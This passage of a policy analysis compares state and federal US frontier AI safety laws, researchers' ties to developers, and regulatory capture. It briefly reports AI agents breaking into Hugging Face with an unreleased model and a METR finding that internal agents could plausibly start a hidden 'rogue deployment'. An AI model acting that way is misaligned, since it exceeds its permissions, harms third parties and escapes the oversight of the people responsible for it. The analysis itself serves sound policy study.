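Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident too. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said that California could by now have been working on mandatory audits and on duties to prevent a loss of control. Both men already wanted stricter rules before the hack. A duty to be able to shut a model down does not help much until somebody notices that it has escaped. Their case for audits is stronger, because METR and Redwood could investigate only with OpenAI's permission and agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had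 worked. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

OpenAI may also have broken its own framework. Fortune (2026) quoted experts who thought the unreleased model in the attack met the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, which requires safeguards even during development. If they are right, OpenAI could be liable under SB 53 whether or not it had to report the break-in. The company did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

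Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation that month, served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" and its safety claims deceptive. California could bring nuisance and deception claims long before SB 53, so winning on those grounds would not show that SB 53's penalties work.

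## New York, Illinois and Congress: copies and changes of the California model

In June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it later rewrote to resemble California's. Governor Hochul agreed to sign the act that December in exchange for extensive amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

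### How New York's bill changed

The June text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

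Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators won back some of their provisions. The final version is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
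|---|---|---|
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Outside audits | None | None |
| Whistleblower section | None | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
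| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

New York's amendments moved most of this towards SB 53. They cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, and the amended act uses California's list of ten subjects for a safety framework. It also repeats California's justification for the duties, the finding that the major developers had already established such frameworks voluntarily.

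The bill's sponsors had wanted to select companies by what they spend on computing, which would have covered well-funded developers with little revenue. It might also have covered more Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenues according to City & State New York.

The rewrite did make the law stricter in two ways. It lowered the number of casualties that count as catastrophic from 100 to more than 50. It also dropped a requirement that would have made it harder to hold a developer responsible when someone else used its model to cause harm. Under the June text, the developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the other person's conduct had to be a "probable consequence" of those activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

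Accounts differ on when New York's bill lost its audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the state "initially passed" one, but the June text contains none. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill as introduced required third-party auditors, and an earlier amendment removed that requirement. Hochul's negotiations therefore cannot explain the loss of audits, though they do explain the loss of the release ban.

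Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, which is a fifth of California's 15 days. The period also starts earlier, once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But the amended act copies California's narrow definition of an incident, so New York will probably not get many more reports than California. The June version would have covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than the final definition, which is almost the same as the one that California officials thought the break-in did not meet.

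The new office may matter more than the deadline. It can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements without new legislation. Large developers must file a statement with it every two years, naming their main owners. They must also pay its running costs, and the department sets each developer's share. Unlike the members of the Frontier Model Forum, they cannot withdraw funding if they dislike a decision.

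Legislators also changed the wording, so that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" its risks, rather than how it "approaches" them, as in California. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, called the law the strongest in the country. That was a fair claim in December 2025, although the version first passed was considerably stronger.

### What Illinois added

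Illinois started from the same text and added the audits that California and New York had dropped. Its Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, 2026, and its House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

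From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the procedure:

- The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.
- The developer opens its unredacted documents to the auditor, but may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises.
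- The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

In the dispute over whether OpenAI broke its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders had only the published text to argue from. An auditor could have read the internal records and reported what the company did.

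But the audit covers compliance with the framework, not safety. The developer chooses the framework's thresholds, so a company with vague promises can pass easily even if its models are dangerous. The developer also selects and pays the auditor, who presumably wants to be hired again the next year. The law is weaker on personal ties than Anthropic's own policy for outside reviewers, because it requires the audit report to disclose conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff but does not ban them.

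Illinois also has to find the auditors. In *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, MultiState expects the AI safety community to use the period before 2028 to build the necessary expertise. If it does, the law will have turned some safety researchers into a profession that both companies and officials rely on, similar to a licensed profession but without state licensing. A new type of expert is one of the traces of co-production set out earlier, and Illinois would have helped to create one, though it cannot be observed yet.

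| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Framework | Required since January 2026 | Required from January 2027, "in detail" | Required from January 2028 |
| Audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
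| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three laws are. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template. The second description seems more accurate for frontier developers, because a company can meet nearly all the duties in the table by writing one detailed framework, hiring one auditor and reporting every incident within 72 hours. A company also has little choice but to comply, since legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

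### Does only existing practice become law?

Illinois passed a requirement for outside audits, which California and New York had failed to do. This suggests that states can require more than companies already do, since outside audits were not among the nine elements that METR looked for in company policies. Technology lobbyists fought the Illinois bill hard, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join that campaign, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. OpenAI backed the bill while industry trade groups opposed it, da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

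By then, Anthropic had promised roughly yearly outside reviews of its own compliance. But legislators had proposed audit requirements first, in SB 1047 in 2024 and in New York's bill as introduced in 2025. There is no evidence that those bills persuaded Anthropic. Still, it is hard to say that the law simply copied industry, because states proposed audits before a company adopted a version of them and a state made them compulsory.

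Promises to withhold a model that is too dangerous were much more common in company policies than provisions for outside auditing, but none of the three states requires developers to withhold such a model. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required this, and New York deleted its release ban.

A better generalization is that states have passed duties that leave the release decision with the developer. An audit can embarrass a company, and a late report can cost it a million dollars, but neither stops a product launch. A company may sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous model and still not want a court to decide whether it should have held one back. This generalization is based on a few closely related bills, and it doesn't show who blocked the measures that failed.

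### Laws that developers wrote for Congress

Developers also drafted their own model legislation. Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal included the four basic duties that CSIS found in every text it compared, but omitted the state bills' requirement to protect model weights.

OpenAI's plan for Congress, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, asks for more. It calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states first work out a shared law and Congress then adopts it. Its requirements include security for unreleased weights, protection for whistleblowers and an annual outside audit. The sentence on audits is nearly identical to one in SB 315, which the Illinois House had passed six days earlier. OpenAI appears to have followed the bill's wording, although it supported the bill and might have helped word it.

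The plan covers fewer incidents than the state laws, because it would have companies report only critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". Later that summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using a model the company had not released.

OpenAI also wants to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release, once the centre has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. If it missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. That protects companies from an indefinite wait, but Congress could also make the requirement ineffective by underfunding the centre. OpenAI does ask for more funding for CAISI, which suggests that this is not its aim.

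In return, Congress would preempt (override) state laws that regulate the same risks.

### What Congress has proposed

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, bears the same date as OpenAI's plan, so neither can have copied the other's published version. The draft would have written existing federal AI programmes into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

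The bipartisan draft bill would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and displaced a California law on disclosing training data. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and the conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

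A revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Obernolte as its sponsor and Trahan among five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It keeps the 10^26 threshold but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the figures, which cover the previous 36 months:

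| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Reports on new models and incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework and annual audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing review by a licensed verifier |

A start-up that earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would be exempt from the main duties in all three states, but it would count as large under the federal bill. The federal bill would therefore partly address the complaint of New York's sponsors, though a developer with almost no revenue would still have only the lightest duties, however much it spent.

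The licensed verifiers would go further than the Illinois auditors by judging whether a company's safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, that means the safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the state laws sets such a standard. It would be difficult to apply, because a developer could claim enormous benefits, such as new medicines, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against a small chance of catastrophe.

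A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Congress is considering this power to stop models after every state dropped or rejected a comparable rule. The federal power is limited to emergencies, so it is narrower than New York's ban, which would have applied to any unreasonable risk.

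Other clauses are also tougher than their state counterparts. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million per day, so publishing a framework a month late could cost a developer $30 million. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. This rule would have given officials a much clearer basis for demanding a report on the Hugging Face break-in.

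The bill is weaker on whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the bill would create a channel for employees to report incidents but dropped the June draft's industry-wide protections. An employee could therefore lose their job for using the channel.

The FRONTIER Act would preempt less state law than the June draft. It would stop states from adding obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and verification, and incident reporting. Its summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. California's training-data law would probably survive, as would general consumer law and rules protecting children. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal law. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent AI audits, had criticised the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser praised the new bill's narrower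 preemption and strong audit provisions.

Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal standard, but only if that standard requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal law that preempted SB 315 would override this clause too, because a state cannot set conditions on preemption.

None of this was law by mid-September 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. One would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from advanced AI developers, a description that matches the FRONTIER Act.

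The Senate was working on a separate bill that could go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, though companies could challenge these decisions in federal court. The senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had cancelled a session to consider AI legislation before the August recess, but said in September that the committee might still hold one.

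OpenAI had asked for evaluations that could not block a release, so the powers to stop a model are the clearest sign that Congress was not just copying developers' proposals. They are also the clauses most like those California and New York gave up. If Congress removes them in negotiations but keeps preemption, the federal law could be weaker than the Illinois law it replaces.

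## Safety researchers as independent experts or as partners of developers

Illinois will need outside auditors by 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would create a need for licensed verifiers. AI safety researchers have the most relevant experience, and they have already given legislators definitions of danger and ways to test for it. How far officials should trust them depends partly on whether they can tell developers unwelcome things without putting their own position at risk.

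### Haas's four marks of an epistemic community

Haas (1992) argued that networks of experts, or epistemic communities, gain influence when officials face a problem they do not understand, often after a shock. The experts interpret the problem for officials, and their influence lasts if they get government posts. AI policy has followed this sequence fairly closely. The release of ChatGPT was the shock, and in 2023 Britain set up a taskforce and planned to recruit AI researchers into it.

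Haas gave such a community four marks:

- shared values, which give members a reason to act
- shared causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would help
- shared standards of validity, meaning criteria for judging evidence that the members set themselves
- a common policy aim

Interest groups can also share values and a policy aim. Haas thought that experts would withdraw from the debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. AI safety researchers have not faced a clear test of this, because the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against a prediction that one will come.

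Most safety researchers care a great deal about preventing catastrophe, but they share fewer beliefs about what would cause or prevent one. Most accept that a very capable model could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control, but they disagree about whether a careful company reduces the danger by building such models itself. Anthropic argues that a developer that falls behind can no longer do safety research on leading models. People who want development halted tend to think that each additional competitor speeds up the race.

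The safety research community is weakest on standards of validity. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person did all the coding, and with only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent. Even 28 percent would be low for a field whose claims can influence whether a company releases a model.

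Part of the reason may be that, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths in the process. Still, Haas requires only standards that members accept among themselves, and the interviews in *Studying People to Study AI* suggest that technical safety researchers share a preference for quantitative tests.

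Safety researchers broadly support testing for dangerous capabilities, but some want to halt frontier AI development while others work for the companies doing it. This split doesn't necessarily disqualify them as an epistemic community. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who shaped nuclear arms control were several factions with common ground against their rivals.

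The AI safety community therefore looks like an epistemic community with loose standards of evidence and a serious internal dispute. Haas's criteria for an epistemic community do not include independence from industry, so meeting them does not make the AI safety community independent. He did consider cooperation between experts in different countries a strong sign of an epistemic community if material interests did not bind those experts together, but many AI safety researchers have material ties to developers. Earlier studies offer little guidance on such a case. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) found that most of these studies looked narrowly at groups of scientists.

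### How the community recruits and spreads

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues are more confident that this is one coherent community. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), they argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future matters a great deal morally) have merged. They examined the practices that hold the community together at four sites: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

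These practices reinforce each other. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers that other members post on the forums. By then the community has influenced the student's reading, career and idea of what counts as good research.

Their main claim about influence is that members have spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which "ensures their continued input" into the global debate, according to the abstract that CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, published for a talk on the work. The numbers support the claim that the community has spread. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than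 a thousand in 2025, and attributes much of the growth to active recruiting and training. (80,000 Hours gives career advice to potential recruits, so it is partly describing its own success.)

Frazier pointed out that a letter calling for a moratorium on AI development drew headlines but did nothing to slow the industry. He also thought that nobody could define the safety community precisely, which is hard to reconcile with Ahmed and colleagues' description of it as coherent. Because Ahmed and colleagues did not study AI ethics researchers in depth, they cannot show whether safety researchers are unusual in recruiting and promoting one another.

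### Money and jobs

The best-known account of the funding is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). It is about Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been the roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Karnofsky later wrote the post defending Anthropic's move away from hard commitments.

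The same grant-maker paid for much of the outside expertise that the US government used. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $97 million in two grants. The think tank RAND received $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That September its chief executive, Jason Matheny, joined Anthropic's five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust. RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest and that Matheny had no financial interest in the company.

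Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology experts in government and think tanks. By late 2023 more than a dozen Horizon AI fellows were at work. Majority leader Chuck Schumer's three lead senators on AI each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers. A congressional watchdog at the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

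Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. However, Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it also valued "ideological diversity". Open Philanthropy described its OpenAI grant as support for safety work rather than an investment, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

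These links prove that developers and their potential critics had a funder in common, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone paid for a conclusion. Matheny and other experts with Open Philanthropy ties favoured licensing, as did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Since the developers' leaders disagreed, the experts' support for licensing is hard to explain as simply serving the developers.

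Money may have more influence on what researchers study. One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon an experiment with human participants that would have cost $300,000. Grant programmes from OpenAI and Britain's AISI have mainly targeted technical alignment work. A field funded this way will probably produce more tests of models than studies of people, even if every researcher is honest.

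Coefficient Giving now bars staff from trading securities on a restricted list. It allows them to join outside boards under certain conditions, but encourages them to consider acting as observers instead.

People also move in both directions between developers and public policy work. Blumenthal's fellow went from OpenAI to the Senate, while Cuéllar led California's expert report and later joined Anthropic. A researcher who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though nobody has measured how much this affects published work. Many in AI safety regard an advocate joining a company's policy team as a good way to reduce risk, whereas in most industries people would say the advocate had changed sides.

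### Joint work, and METR's terms

Joint authorship makes it harder to distinguish experts from developers. The white paper that defined frontier models had 24 authors, a third of whom listed an affiliation with a developer or its research arm. Researchers who review a company's work are less closely tied to it. METR has reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and made recommendations on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR published the recommendations with OpenAI's response, so readers can at least check what the company did with the advice.

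METR is a useful case because it works closely with developers but does not take their money. It is funded by donations and refuses any that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. This rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. She admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". For example, it has to compete for staff with the companies, which are offering very high pay.

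METR still accepts significant free use of developers' models for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. It also receives money from AISI and has a small contract with the European AI Office, which give it government ties that the Frontier Model Forum lacks.

Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment from developers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that they should receive fair compensation and their field should model itself on larger, established industries. Financial auditors, for example, charge the companies they audit. Payment would let evaluators grow without waiting for donors, but it would make them depend on clients they could lose. METR has avoided this financial dependence, though a developer can still withdraw METR's access.

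The terms on which safety researchers get access to models have improved. When METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model, it worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its results would affect a release. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that nobody should regard it as having "audited" either model.

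In February and March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how they used them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the nonpublic evidence that METR wanted to use, according to posts by METR collected in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

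METR also keeps strict secrecy internally. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model or which developer it belongs to, and they refer to it by a codename.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. No developer would have chosen that conclusion, so dependence on access has not silenced METR. That dependence may still have affected its work, but outsiders cannot tell which findings METR softened, if any, or which questions it decided not to ask. Each company may also have found the conclusion easier to accept because it applied to three competitors as well.

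### The same people in several processes

CSIS cites two people to show how the rules came to resemble each other. Yoshua Bengio backed SB 1047 and then helped write the EU code, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and California's expert report.

Developers resisted outside evaluation, but Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", and a report that Bommasani co-wrote took a similar view. In this case, overlapping membership spread an idea that would burden developers.

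CSIS notes that people from the Global South were also conspicuously absent from this narrow group, although the rules cover products sold worldwide.

### Four kinds of safety researcher

Some company employees have shown independence by leaving. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so he was objecting to OpenAI rather than to working for developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI the same year, gave stronger evidence of independence when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected this to cost him shares worth a great deal of money.

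The non-profits METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The Midas Project, another non-profit, worked from outside the company and could be blunter when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

Campaigners are even more distant from the companies. PauseAI wants development of the most advanced AI to stop, and the founder of its US branch, Holly Elmore, spoke at a Stop the AI Race protest. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* contrasts such protests with a technical community that raised the alarm before building a broad coalition. Describing "the AI safety community" as a partner of industry therefore excludes these campaigners.

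| Group | Main ties to developers | Evidence of independence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employees | Salary and often shares | Some have resigned and criticised their employer | Most criticism stays inside the company |
| Funded non-profits | Access to models; sometimes donors with links to developers | METR and Redwood published unwelcome findings | A company can refuse access next time |
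| Academics | Joint papers, some grants, later jobs | Bengio backed rules that developers opposed | They see little of unreleased models |
| Campaigners | Few | They ask for development to stop | They can seldom check a company's claims |

The table is simplified, since one person can belong to two groups or move between them. Still, it suggests that the researchers who know most about unreleased models usually depend most on the companies that own those models. Officials therefore need advice from more than one group, and should ask what each adviser would lose by disagreeing with a developer.

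### What researchers think of company evidence

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Jessica Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, mainly to learn why the field does so little research with human participants. Interviewees also raised concerns about evidence from industry. A policy manager at a European non-profit complained that people trust AI companies' results because the companies employ the best scientists, even though those companies have business reasons to make their models look extremely robust.

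Other interviewees shared these doubts about rigour and neutrality. One academic thought that companies should be "more academic" if they do risky research. But interviewees also valued companies' talented staff and their data on how people use AI, which academics can rarely get elsewhere. A student in technical research suspected that safety researchers, for their part, were prejudiced against traditional academia.

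Bo and colleagues add that industry papers tend to receive more citations than academic ones, so companies influence which questions and methods other researchers take seriously. They suggest that journals and conferences require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. Their interviews mostly reflect an outsider's view of industry, since 14 of the 17 interviewees worked or studied in academia and only one worked for a company. The team also recruited interviewees mainly through one conference.

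### Whether to work with developers

One argument for cooperation is that it gives safety researchers access. METR needed companies' help to study the agents they use internally, and no American law would have compelled the companies to provide it. Cooperation is also fast. Companies adopted METR's idea of a frontier safety policy two years before any US state required one. Researchers inside a company can also affect a product directly, as OpenAI's safety staff did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

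Opponents reply that companies can undo what cooperation achieves. When Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, the outside researchers who had worked on the original idea had no power to stop it. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent researchers from warning anyone about a danger they discover. Perhaps most seriously, a company can gain credibility from its association with an evaluator. METR denied that it had audited GPT-4 and Claude, presumably because some people were inclined to think it had.

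Over time, researchers who work with a company every week may also come to see its constraints as reasonable and stop proposing rules that it would reject. This effect is harder to document. Critics see it as a form of capture, although a researcher might instead change position after learning how difficult a rule would be to follow.

Both views have merit, and the terms of cooperation probably matter more than cooperation itself. A researcher who can publish an unwelcome conclusion without permission is in a much better position than one who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, as METR's history illustrates. The Illinois audits will change one of those terms, because access to a company's safety documents will no longer depend on the company's willingness to share them.

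## Regulatory capture: what the claim requires and what studies found

To establish that an industry captured a law, a critic has to prove that the industry influenced the law and that the public was worse off as a result. Close ties between companies, researchers and officials are not enough. Accusations against AI developers often include evidence of influence but assume the harm to the public.

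### From Stigler to a two-part test

The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes his conclusion that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In Stigler's model, established firms want regulation because a licence or an expensive standard keeps new competitors out. They tend to get it because each firm gains a great deal from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it. (Americans worried about undue corporate influence long before anyone called it capture. The historian William Novak traces the concern well back into the nineteenth century, according to The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*)

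Scholars now use a broader definition of capture. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. The definition can apply to companies that want a strict rule as well as those that weaken or block one. It excludes bad rules that officials write without industry influence and good rules that a company persuades them to write.

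A rule can also benefit the companies it regulates without being a product of capture. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) built a mathematical model in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm adapts it for a particular use. When an appropriate standard binds both firms, each can rely on the other to meet it, and the product ends up safer and more capable than with no regulation. A weak standard that binds only the specialist can backfire. The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues reported that companies have pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on the models themselves. If the mathematical model is realistic, that kind of lobbying could hurt the public, and the public could benefit from a rule that developers welcome.

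Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard of proof. In it, Carpenter asks anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could prove wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
- show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it

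Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite Carpenter's caution that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or if the rules and the agency were completely replaced. It is weak if industry influence has made regulation less useful but the public is still better off with it. Dickinson warns that technology-specific laws entrench the largest technology companies, and prefers to rely on general law, such as liability for fraud and injury. That is a sensible response to strong capture, but under weak capture, repeal would harm the public and might be what the industry wants.

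### What the experts feared

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They also listed 15 ways industry can influence policy, three of which come from James Kwak's work on cultural capture. The table shows the four ways that came up most often.

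| Mechanism | Interviews | What it means | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | Company safety policies become the default model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade groups lobby officials directly | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence researchers, who then influence officials | Academics need companies' computing power |
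| Information management | 9 | Companies control what officials find out | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |

The interviewer showed each expert a list of mechanisms and asked which mattered most, so the figure of 15 means nearly all of them recognised agenda-setting, not that they thought of it unprompted.

Even so, events have supported the experts' concern that voluntary policies and commitments were setting the agenda for regulation. In 2025, California made such policies compulsory. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting is not always harmful, since self-regulation can be beneficial.

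Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all, which is nearly the reverse of Stigler's model. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors. One expert thought that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to codify what it already does, because it would then pay little to comply while its rivals had to catch up. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that the bill would formalise leading developers' existing practices. That argument is consistent with the motive the staffer described, but equally consistent with a sincere wish to stop competitors from cutting corners.

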